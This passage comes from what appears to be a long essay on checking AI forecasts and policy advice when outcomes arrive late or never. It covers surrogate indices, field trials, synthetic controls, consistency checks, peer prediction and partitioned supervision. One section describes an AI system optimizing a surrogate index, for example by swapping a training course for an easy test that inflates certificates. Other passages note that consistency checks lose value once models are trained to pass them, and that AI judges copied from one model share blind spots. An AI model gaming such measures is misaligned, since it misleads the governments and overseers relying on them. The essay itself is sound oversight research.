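This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over longer periods. With only 38 resolved questions, each person's accuracy score was partly luck, which would hide a modest correlation. But even a strong correlation would have shown only which estimates the better forecasters preferred, not whether those estimates were right.

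Outcomes may never settle a disagreement about a rare catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 1 percent chance by 2100 and another gives it 6 percent. If it hasn't happened by then, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower estimate is 99/94, or about 1.05, so people will have waited more than 70 years and learned almost nothing about which forecaster was right.

A 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues provides some direct evidence on more ordinary long-range questions. It examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster, as forecasts looked further ahead, on the subjects where expertise gave no advantage at short range. A good short-range record on a subject may therefore be some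 evidence of long-range accuracy on it, though the study covered only slow-changing matters and human forecasters.

There is hardly any evidence of this kind for AI systems. The Cup's questions all resolve within about four months, and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their predictions over several years. A developer could train a model only on old text and ask it about the following decades, but this would be another backtest, with the same risks of leaks and biased questions.

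### Forecasts about actions nobody took

A government considering a pension reform needs to know what would happen with and without the reform, but only the forecast for the option it chooses can resolve. Prediction markets deal with this by refunding bets on the other option. An AI system could therefore have an excellent record on what governments will do and how economies will grow, even though nobody has checked its forecasts for the options that governments rejected.

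The forecasts that do resolve can also mislead. In this invented example, the economy is in crisis half the time, and a government is more likely to reform pensions during a crisis:

| Economy | Chance of reform | Chance of a large deficit with reform | Chance without reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| No crisis | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The reform lowers the chance of a large deficit by 10 percentage points whether or not there is a crisis. But most reforms happen in a crisis, so 50 percent of governments that reform end up with a large deficit, compared with 30 percent of those that don't. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a crisis is coming should give those two probabilities, and would be perfectly calibrated. But a minister who used them to decide whether to reform would reject a policy that makes a large deficit less likely.

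A forecaster can reduce this problem by making separate forecasts for different circumstances that affect both the decision and the result, such as a crisis and normal times. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person to forecast but not for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something similar, though no studies have measured how well it works. The method depends on an expert or the AI system thinking of the circumstances that matter.

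Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Without outcomes, researchers can still check whether a system's forecasts are consistent with one another, or score forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, but neither method shows what would have happened if the rejected option had been chosen.

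The institute is now using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilizations, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, so they can observe the results of both options. If an AI system can't distinguish a policy's effects in Freeciv from the circumstances that led to the policy, it is unlikely to do better with real governments. Success in Freeciv would demonstrate this skill only in a world with known rules.

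## Strategy and policy advice, where outcomes come late or never

Suppose a government asks an AI system how to get unemployed people back to work, and the system proposes a national job-training program. Anyone who has been out of work for six months would get help with job applications, then a short course designed with local employers. Several labour economists read the plan and doubt it will achieve much.

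Past programs give the economists some reason to doubt the AI system's plan. Slides from Innovation Growth Lab (2026) describe the average effect of government employment programs as small or close to zero. But they also report earnings gains of 10 to 25 percent from programs that prepare people for a particular industry and involve employers. The plan has features of both kinds of program, so the economists can't reject it on past results alone.

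### Why nobody can simply try the plan

The government could adopt the plan and see what happens, but the result would be much weaker evidence than the score of a Go match. As with the pension reform, the government has only one country to try it in, so if unemployment falls, nobody can tell whether it would have fallen anyway. The most important benefits may also take a decade to appear. Social Finance notes that the United States has over 20,000 providers of workforce training, yet little is known about their long-term effects.

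People also change their behaviour in response to a plan. If the government pays training companies for each trainee who finds a job, some companies will choose applicants who would have found one anyway. In war or business, opponents try to make a strategy fail, so one that worked once may not work again. People may also disagree about whether a training program should aim to put the most people into work or raise wages the most, and the same plan may not do both.

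Waiting solves only some of these problems:

| Question about the program | Difficulty | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Do people in a trial of the program earn more nine years later? | The answer comes late | Predictions from early results |
| What would national unemployment have been without it? | Nobody can observe the answer | Comparisons with similar countries |
| Should it help many people a little, or the worst-off a lot? | People disagree about what matters | A public decision about goals |

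### Predicting a late result from early ones

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate long-term effects without waiting for them. The method combines several surrogate outcomes, such as first-year employment and earnings, into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

The method needs two sets of data. One is a trial of the new program, with early results only. The other is a set of older records that contain both early and late results for similar people. Researchers use the older records to learn how early results predict late ones. They then make a prediction for everyone in the trial and compare the averages of the two groups. If the trial assigned people at random, the calculation is:

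μ(s, x) = average of Y in the older records among people with S = s and X = x

estimated effect = average of μ(S, X) with the program − average of μ(S, X) without it

Here Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of early results, and X is what researchers knew about each person beforehand, such as age and past earnings. The prediction μ is the *surrogate index*.

In an invented example, people in the older records who had a job after 18 months earned $8,000 more per year a decade later than similar people who didn't. Those with a training certificate earned $2,000 more. If the new program raises the share of people with a job by 5 percentage points and the share with a certificate by 20 points, the predicted gain is 0.05 × $8,000 + 0.20 × $2,000, or $800 a year per person.

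The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** After allowing for X, nothing that affects the results also affects who gets the program. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** Once researchers know a person's early results and background, knowing whether that person was in the program tells them nothing more about the long-term outcome. This fails if, for example, trainees make contacts who help them only years later.
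- **Comparability:** Early results predict late ones in the same way in the older records and in the trial. This could fail if a recession has made early jobs less likely to last.

Surrogacy can also fail because of an unrecorded factor. Suppose motivated people find jobs sooner and also earn more later. If the program gets less-motivated people into early jobs, they will later earn less than the index predicts from the older records. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes extending the method to handle such hidden factors.

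Researchers can't use the two data sets to test whether these assumptions all hold, because the trial data don't include long-term results and the older records don't show who took part in a program. Somebody who understands job training therefore has to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable.

### Six quarters instead of nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a 1980s California program that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, the trial had 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 in the control group. Over the 36 quarters (nine years) that researchers followed them, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2) and earnings by $249 a quarter.

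To see whether early results would have been enough, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other California locations, ignoring which of them had been in the program. The table compares the index's estimates with those of a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of early results | Estimate from the surrogate index | Average effect so far |
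|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |
| 24 | 6.4 points | 8.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate very close to the true 6.4 points, while the simpler method's estimate was nearly twice the true effect. Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could get, which raised employment quickly, but much of the gain later faded. Companies often use something like the simpler method. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which describes how industry estimates long-run effects, calls it an "autosurrogate", meaning that the short-run effect on a measure, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, is used as the estimate of the long-run effect on the same measure.

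Predicting the nine-year average was slightly easier than it seems, because the average includes the six quarters already observed. Those quarters contribute about 2 of the 6.4 points. For the other 30 quarters, the index implied an average effect of 5.0 points and the actual average was 5.3, so the prediction was still impressively close.

Because the full results existed, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. With six quarters of data, they found no significant violation of surrogacy for employment, but comparability failed. Over the nine years, the employment rate in Riverside was about 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early results and background. The estimate could still be accurate if this difference was the same for everyone in Riverside, since it would then affect both trial groups equally and cancel out, but not if it mainly affected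 people with early jobs.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include negative effects, so the data alone couldn't establish that the program helped.

An official using the method in the 1980s also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough and three were too few. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. If the same six-quarter index worked for many job programs, a government would have a much better reason to trust it for the next one.

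### When an AI system aims at the early measures

The surrogate index is much less reliable if the AI system that designs the program also optimizes for it. In the invented example, a certificate is associated with $2,000 in extra earnings because people used to have to learn something to get one. If the AI system replaces the course with an easy online test that raises the share of people with certificates by 60 points instead of 20, the predicted gain doubles to $1,600 a year. But if the test teaches nothing, the real gain is only the $400 from employment, half of what the original course would have achieved.

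This breaks surrogacy, because a certificate from the new program predicts lower earnings than one from elsewhere. It also breaks comparability, because the certificates in the older records were harder to get. An AI system could cause both problems without intending to deceive anyone, by comparing thousands of designs and recommending the one with the highest predicted gain.

Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. People who click on an informative advertisement are more likely to buy the product, but a clickbait advertisement can get many clicks without making anyone want the product. They recommend adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website. This helps, but a system that searches widely enough may find a way to raise both measures without raising sales.

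Still, a good surrogate index can be a better target than raw early results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies by their revenue over 18 months. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those using actual 18-month revenue. A policy that targeted revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the status quo. But these policies chose among treatments that researchers had already tried, and new treatments invented by an AI system could change the relationship between early and late results in more ways.

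The government could withhold some early measures from the AI system and use them only to check its plan. For example, it could ask employers after a year whether former trainees can do the work. If certificates have risen sharply but employers see no difference, the index is probably too high. The government should also follow a random sample of people for the full nine years, since the arrhythmia trial showed that even a convincing surrogate can badly mislead experts.

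### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

A field trial can test advice directly by giving it to some people and not to others. Otis and colleagues did this with small businesses in Kenya in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 640 owners took part from May to November 2023, in trades such as food, agriculture and car washing. A randomly chosen half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp. Four-fifths of the owners had never used generative AI.

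On average, the adviser had no significant effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial improved by just over 15 percent, while those that had been doing badly got about 8 percent worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out.

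An expert who had only read the conversations would probably have missed this, because the advice could look equally sensible for both groups and the harm appeared only when people acted on it. The finding also suggests that a better model might not help weaker businesses much unless it helps them choose among its suggestions.

The trial was fairly small for these questions. If half of the businesses gained 15 percent and half lost 8 percent, the average gain would be 3.5 percent, which is easy to miss. Without adjusting for earlier performance, a trial of 640 businesses has 80 percent power only if the average effect is at least about 0.22 standard deviations. To detect a difference in effect between the stronger and weaker halves with the same power, that difference would have to be at least 0.44, and Otis and colleagues found 0.27. Adjusting makes a trial more sensitive, but a subgroup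 finding still needs to be replicated, preferably with a newer model.

### From a pilot to a whole country

The government can test parts of the job-training plan in the same way, for example by offering the program at randomly chosen job centres. But a successful pilot may not predict the national result. If a trainee gets a job that another unemployed person would otherwise have got, the trainee counts as a success in the pilot even though total employment hasn't risen.

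A pilot can measure this if its designers plan for it. In a French trial published in 2013, Bruno Crépon and colleagues randomly varied the share of young job seekers who were offered help in 235 local labour markets. Those offered help were more likely to have a stable job after eight months. But part of the gain came at the expense of job seekers who weren't offered help, especially where jobs were scarce, and the gains didn't last. A simpler trial that only compared people who got help with people who didn't would have overstated the benefit to the country.

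Even without displacement, a program may do worse at scale than in published research. A *nudge* is a small change in how people are offered a choice, such as a reminder letter. In *RCTs to scale*, DellaVigna and Linos compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 trials involving 23 million people, including all the trials run by two of the largest government-style "nudge units" in the United States. The published nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for those from the nudge units.

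DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70 percent of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points. Journals prefer significant results, which tend to be overestimates in small trials. Differences in the nudges themselves explain most of the remaining gap. An economist or AI system that has learned mainly from journals is therefore likely to expect too much from a new program.

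### How well experts predict trials

If experts could predict the results of field trials, a government could rely more on their opinion of a plan it can't test. The evidence on whether they can is mixed.

In a 2018 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to predict the results of 15 ways to motivate people at a dull typing task, such as different payments or a comparison with other workers. The academics' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. Academic rank and citations did not predict who forecast well. Non-experts made larger errors but ranked the methods about as well as the academics.

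A *megastudy* tests many treatments at once on the same outcome. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues published one in which teams of scientists designed 54 programs to encourage exercise among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Forty-five percent of the programs significantly increased gym visits during the four weeks they ran, but only 8 percent had a measurable effect afterwards. Outside judges failed to predict which programs would work best.

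The two results are compatible. It isn't hard to guess that people will work harder for higher pay, but it is hard to rank 54 gym programs that all came from scientists who thought they would work. Similarly, rejecting a hopeless research idea is easier than choosing between two good ones. Economists may be able to recognize a bad job-training plan without being able to say which of ten reasonable plans is best.

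Experience with unpublished trials also seems to improve forecasts. In an early version of their paper on nudges, DellaVigna and Linos reported that most forecasters overestimated the effects in the nudge units' trials, but professionals who worked on nudges were almost exactly right on average. They had presumably seen many trials that never reached a journal, which gave them the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition.

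### How well language models predict trials

Language models have matched groups of experts in several comparisons. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, against 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was 0.07.

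A larger study, by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, used 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 Americans. GPT-4 ranked the treatments well, but Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't rule out this error. Combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. GPT-4's correlations were lower for a separate set of megastudies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

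Survey experiments mostly measure what people say after reading something, which is much easier to simulate than what they do over time, such as during a year of looking for work. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models predicted the results of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78 percent accuracy. Accuracy was lower on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. Because the experiments came from well-known publications, some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

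Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, reduced this risk by testing models on results published after their knowledge cut-offs. The models had no web access and based their forecasts on the plans that researchers had registered before their studies. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations across 862 questions from 21 papers.

This number needs a comparison, because most effects in the studies were small. Judging by its standard error, GAIN raised employment in Riverside by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. A typical error would therefore be small enough to distinguish a program like Riverside's from a useless one, but not a program with a quarter of its effect. Vivalt also calculated the mean squared error, which gives large mistakes more weight:

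| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect, for every question | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error was 47 percent lower than the error from always predicting no effect. Some of the remaining error came from chance variation in the trial results, which no forecaster could have predicted.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. A government could use these ranges to decide what to pilot, because a trial is most useful where the forecast is uncertain and the result could change the decision.

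Vivalt did not compare the models with human forecasters on these questions, so her study can't show that the models predict trials better than economists do. She also chose studies with detailed plans, whose results may be easier to predict. Only two of the 39 studies she began with were not randomized: one on school phone bans and one on restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Her results offer little evidence about national policies that nobody can randomize.

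Forecasts are also less reliable when an AI system uses them to choose its own proposal. Suppose it considers 1,000 programs that would each have an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and its forecast errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest forecast will be about 0.37, more than seven times the true effect. The government should get a new forecast of the chosen program from people or models that played no part in choosing it, though they may make the same mistakes as the system.

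### Comparing a country with a mixture of others

After a country introduces a policy, economists can estimate what would have happened without it by using a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of places without the policy that closely matched the country before the policy began. For instance, an average weighted 50 percent Austria, 30 percent Denmark and 20 percent Ireland might match the country's unemployment rate over the previous 15 years. If unemployment three years later is 5.0 percent in the country and 5.6 percent in the weighted average, economists would estimate that the policy lowered unemployment by 0.6 percentage points.

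The best-known example is a tobacco-control program that Californians voted for in 1988. Alberto Abadie and colleagues compared California with a mixture of five other states and estimated that by 2000 the program had lowered annual cigarette sales by about 26 packs per person. To test this, they repeated the analysis for each of 38 states without such a program, as if it had adopted one. After 1988, the gap between a state's sales and those of its comparison mixture grew by a larger factor in California than in any of the other states. A result that extreme would happen by chance about 1 time in 39.

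With only 20 comparison countries, the p-value for the job-training program could be no lower than 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent, however large the program's effect. The estimated effect would also include the effects of anything else that happened in the country at the same time, such as a boom in exports. An expert on the country is well placed to notice such events.

Economists can test the mixture by building it without data from the last few years before the policy and checking whether it predicts those years. A stronger check is to use the method on places where a randomized trial has already measured the effect. They should also choose the comparison countries and the outcome before seeing the results, because someone who tries many mixtures can probably find one that favours the plan.

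Synthetic controls can help the government decide whether to continue the AI system's plan, but not whether to adopt it in the first place. They can also inform other countries considering a similar plan.

### Replaying old decisions

Another way to test an AI adviser is to give it the information that a government had in, say, 1995, ask what it would have done, and compare its advice with history. This can reveal gross errors, such as ignoring a debt crisis that was obvious at the time, which would be a reason not to trust the adviser with future crises.

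But history shows the result of only the option that was chosen. If the adviser recommends what the government did and things went well, it may have matched a decision that succeeded by luck. If it recommends something else, nobody knows how that would have turned out. The adviser may also remember what happened, as in backtests of AI forecasters, and hiding names and dates may not prevent this.

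Replay works better with completed randomized trials, because they show the average result of each option. An AI system could read descriptions of several job programs, choose one for a given group of people, and receive a score based on how similar people did under each program. The trials would have to be unpublished or more recent than the model's training data. A good score would show that the system can choose among programs that researchers thought worth testing, but not necessarily that it can design a new one.

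Off-policy evaluation can also use records of what local officials did, where many of them have made similar decisions. It has the same weaknesses here as in medicine, especially for an unusual plan.

### Simulations and wargames

A simulation can compare any number of policies, but its results depend on its assumptions. Suppose the job-training program places 100,000 people in jobs. If a simulation assumes that 20 percent of those jobs would otherwise have gone to someone else, the estimated gain is 80,000 jobs. If it assumes 80 percent, the estimate falls to 20,000. Running the simulation more times doesn't make either assumption more accurate.

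A simulation is more credible if it has predicted real results that its designers didn't use to build it. For example, a simulated labour market should reproduce the displacement in the French trial before anyone relies on it to estimate displacement from a new program. Simulated people need similar tests. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares real survey respondents with AI copies of them in 19 preregistered studies covering 164 outcomes, and describes five ways the copies distort human behaviour.

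In a *wargame*, people play the sides in a conflict, and umpires or a computer decide the results of their moves. Wargames are useful mainly for discovering responses that planners hadn't considered. In 2002 the American military ran a large exercise called Millennium Challenge, in which a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping. He then launched a surprise attack with missiles and small boats that sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organizers restored the ships and restricted what he could do for the rest of the exercise.

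The attack revealed a threat worth investigating, but a single game couldn't establish how likely such an attack was to succeed in a real war. The result was only as reliable as the computer's assumptions about missiles and ship defences. Engineers can test some of those assumptions separately, which is usually more informative than counting how often each side wins.

AI systems can play thousands of such games, taking the roles of training companies and employers who try to profit from a job program. But if copies of one model play every role, they may all overlook the same response, as copies of a Go program can. Adding human players, different models and an adversary trained to defeat the plan would make the test harder.

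### What experts can still judge

None of these methods can show what a program should achieve. Riverside's approach of taking any job raises employment quickly, but a government that cares more about wages might prefer longer training. The Kenyan trial can't show whether it is acceptable to offer an adviser that helps strong businesses and harms weak ones. Economists have no special authority over such choices, but they can explain what each goal would mean in practice. They can also check that the AI system's plan is designed to meet the government's goal rather than one that is easier to measure.

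Experts can also notice what a plan leaves out. An economist who has worked with job centres might see that the courses run when schools are closed and that the plan includes no childcare. Another might point out that employers could replace existing workers with subsidized trainees. The government can then change the plan or measure the problem in a pilot.

Experts are also needed to judge whether evidence from one place applies in another. Using data on 20 types of development program, Vivalt predicted each study's result from other studies of the same program and outcome. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, so even several earlier trials can leave considerable uncertainty about the next one. An expert can look for reasons the new setting might differ, such as a weaker labour market or less experienced staff.

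The government should probably seek that judgment from people who have run similar programs and seen the results, including the disappointing ones, rather than from the most senior academics.

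## What oversight can use when there is no ground truth

Even when nobody can check whether an AI system's answers are right, people can sometimes show that the answers can't all be right. Suppose a system gives a 60 percent chance that a pension reform will reduce the deficit within ten years and, in a separate session, a 55 percent chance that it won't. The two probabilities should add up to 100 percent, so at least one is wrong. An economist can see this without having an opinion on pensions, but she can't tell from the numbers which one to change.

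### Consistency checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The tester picks questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, asks the system each one separately, and looks for answers that break the relation.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" reports tests of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it. If a position has no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating.

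| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating differs by over 0.05 | Rating differs by over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but sometimes extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning, which fell to 0 percent once Black played the move Leela recommended. Even a beginner can see that one of those numbers is badly wrong. Letting Leela examine eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search program that looked for contradictions found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did, so finding none in random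 checks is only modest reassurance.

GPT-4's answers were inconsistent much more often when it forecast events. In 10.9 percent of cases, the probabilities it gave for an event and for the event not happening added up to less than 80 or more than 120 percent. In 12.5 percent, its answers to different wordings of the same question were more than 20 percentage points apart. Fluri and colleagues also tested whether P(A given B) × P(B) equaled P(B given A) × P(A), as it must. GPT-4 broke this rule in 58.8 percent of cases, though a difference of 0.04 between the two products was enough to count as a violation.

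The same method works where people disagree about the right answer. Experts may disagree about whether a suspect should get bail, but few would say that a worse criminal record should help the suspect's case. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, the older model GPT-3.5 denied bail and then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse.

### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

Passing consistency checks proves much less than failing them. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question never contradicts herself when asked opposite or reworded questions, but her forecasts are useless.

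Researchers often measure a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting at its odds. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example about a stock's return the next day, measured in standard deviations. A model gave a 40 percent chance that the return would fall between −1 and 0, a 38.3 percent chance for 0 to 1, and an 81.7 percent chance for the whole range from −1 to 1. With bets that pay $1, a gambler could buy the two smaller ranges for 78.3 cents and sell the whole range for 81.7 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the gambler keeps about 3 cents whatever the stock does.

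Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events on each of 100 occasions. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91), although their Brier scores differed very little. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had found a similar but weaker link in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Some checks were much more informative than others. Inconsistency about conditional probabilities had a correlation of up to 0.92 with the Brier score, but in one data set, forecasters that were more inconsistent about opposites tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.36).

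Consistency and accuracy may be linked simply because better models are better at both. Paleka and colleagues tested this by building a forecaster that answered related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. A developer who trains a model to pass consistency checks may therefore destroy the checks' value as a sign of accuracy.

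A newer method improved both accuracy and consistency. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) generated related questions for each forecast and had GPT-5.1 answer all of them. A smaller model, trained to reconcile the answers, then read them with the reasoning behind each one and revised them. The Brier score improved by 9.3 percent, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82 to 90 percent. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 percent. Another language model, which reconciled the forecasts without this training, removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4 percent worse.

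But Yuan and colleagues had trained the smaller model partly on questions with known outcomes. Their result shows that reasoning can help decide which of two conflicting forecasts to change, at least when past outcomes are available to learn from. It doesn't show that consistency alone makes forecasts better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment that found the reverse effect, in which training a model on the outcomes of forecasts also made it more consistent.

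The way people ask the questions strongly affects how many contradictions they find. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, asking one model about all 14 events at once almost eliminated contradictions, while adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning, increased them. If the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) forecast the possible outcomes of each event together, that may be why most of them did very well on two simple consistency checks. An official checking an AI adviser should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions, as different users would.

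### Scoring judges without the answer

A government might pay economists to review AI-written plans even though nobody will ever learn which plans were sound. Paying them for agreeing with one another can reward them for not reporting flaws they see. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw, and each economist independently notices a flaw in 70 percent of the flawed plans and mistakenly sees a flaw in 10 percent of the sound ones. When an economist sees a flaw, there is only a 48 percent chance that an honest colleague will report one too, so she is more likely to agree with that colleague if she reports none.

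*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, solves this by converting her report into a forecast of her colleague's report. If she reports a flaw, the government records a 48 percent chance that her colleague will too. If she reports none, it records 15 percent. It then pays her according to the forecast's Brier score, with more money for a lower score. When she has seen a flaw, her expected score is 0.25 if she reports it and 0.36 if she doesn't, so she can expect to earn more by reporting it.

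This works only if her colleagues are honest too. If they all agree never to report a flaw, each of them scores 0.02, compared with an average of 0.15 for honest reviewers. The score also doesn't penalize a mistake that everyone makes. If the economists all learned from the same journals to expect too much from job-training programs, they will approve the same bad plans and earn good scores for doing so.

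In Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, each economist gives an opinion and estimates how many others share it. Opinions that are more common than the group predicted score well. For example, if 30 percent say a plan will fail and the group's average estimate (a geometric mean) was 15 percent, "fail" scores ln(30/15), or 0.69, and "succeed" scores ln(70/85), or −0.19. A separate score rewards accurate estimates of what the others said.

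The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An economist who thinks the plan will fail expects more of her colleagues to predict failure than an economist who thinks it will succeed does. Each economist should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common her own opinion is, which makes it the best one to report.

In 2017 Prelec and colleagues used the same idea to choose answers. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who correctly say "no" also expect to be outnumbered. "No" is therefore more popular than people predict, even if most say "yes". Over 490 questions, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. But the method needs some people who know the right answer, and preferably also know that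 most others don't, so it can't reveal a flaw in a plan if no economist has noticed it.

*Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If the groups can't communicate, studying the evidence is usually the best way to predict what the other group will conclude. In a test on questions that later resolved, forecasters with this incentive were about as accurate as those scored on the outcomes. The method can also score forecasts about policies that a government rejects, because it compares them with the other group's forecasts rather than with outcomes.

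Reciprocal scoring penalizes someone who is right when everyone else is wrong. An economist who realizes that trainees will take jobs from other unemployed people should lower her forecast of a training plan's benefits. If she expects the group she is scored against to miss this, reciprocal scoring rewards her for leaving her forecast too high. The problem is worse when AI models act as the judges, because copies of one model can predict each other's mistakes almost perfectly.

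### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no single expert can identify the right answer. *Partitioned supervision* uses what each expert does know. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a 2026 conference paper, gives the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can rule out heart disease.

Enough of these rejections can be used to estimate an AI system's accuracy. Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, of which one is right, and a specialist rules out one wrong answer at random. If the system's accuracy is *A*, it gives a wrong answer with probability 1 − *A*. That answer is the one the specialist ruled out in 1 of *K* − 1 cases. So if *q* is the share of questions where the system chose the ruled-out answer:

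q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and therefore A = 1 − (K − 1) × q

For example, if each question has five possible answers and the system chooses the ruled-out one 5 percent of the time, we can estimate its accuracy as 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80 percent, without knowing the right answer to any question.

This estimate needs (*K* − 2 + *A*)/*A* times as many questions to be as precise as one based on known answers, or 4.75 times as many in this example. The paper shows how to combine a few known answers with many rejections to reduce the uncertainty. It also reports tests in which rejections alone were enough to evaluate language models and to improve an AI system automatically.

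If specialists mostly rule out obviously wrong answers, the estimate will be too high, because a good AI system rarely chooses those answers. Specialists can also rule out a right answer because it seems strange, a mistake that makes novel answers hard to judge. The estimate is quite sensitive to this mistake. If specialists made it on 2 percent of the questions in the example, regardless of the system's answer, the estimate would fall from 80 to 74 percent.

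Elimination also requires a list of options that includes the right one, and no such list exists for a pension plan. A lawyer can still identify an illegal clause, or an actuary an impossible table, and either objection may be enough to reject the plan as written. But if neither finds a problem, the plan may still have flaws that a lawyer and an actuary can't check for.

### Judging the steps

Process supervision, in which people reward sound steps instead of right answers, has done well in mathematics. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding steps with rewarding answers on school word problems. The two methods led to about the same number of wrong final answers, but good reasoning required rewards for sound steps, either from people or from a model that had learned to imitate their feedback. In the team's best system, 3.4 percent of solutions with a right final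 answer contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0 percent in the best earlier work.

In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps to train a model that scored solutions to competition problems. From 1,860 attempts at each problem, the model picked one with the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. The rate was 72.4 percent for a similar model trained only on final answers.

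In both experiments, the researchers could check the final answers, and people could tell whether a step was sound. An economist can check the arithmetic in a pension plan, but not a step such as "employers will not cut wages in response".

### Hearing both sides

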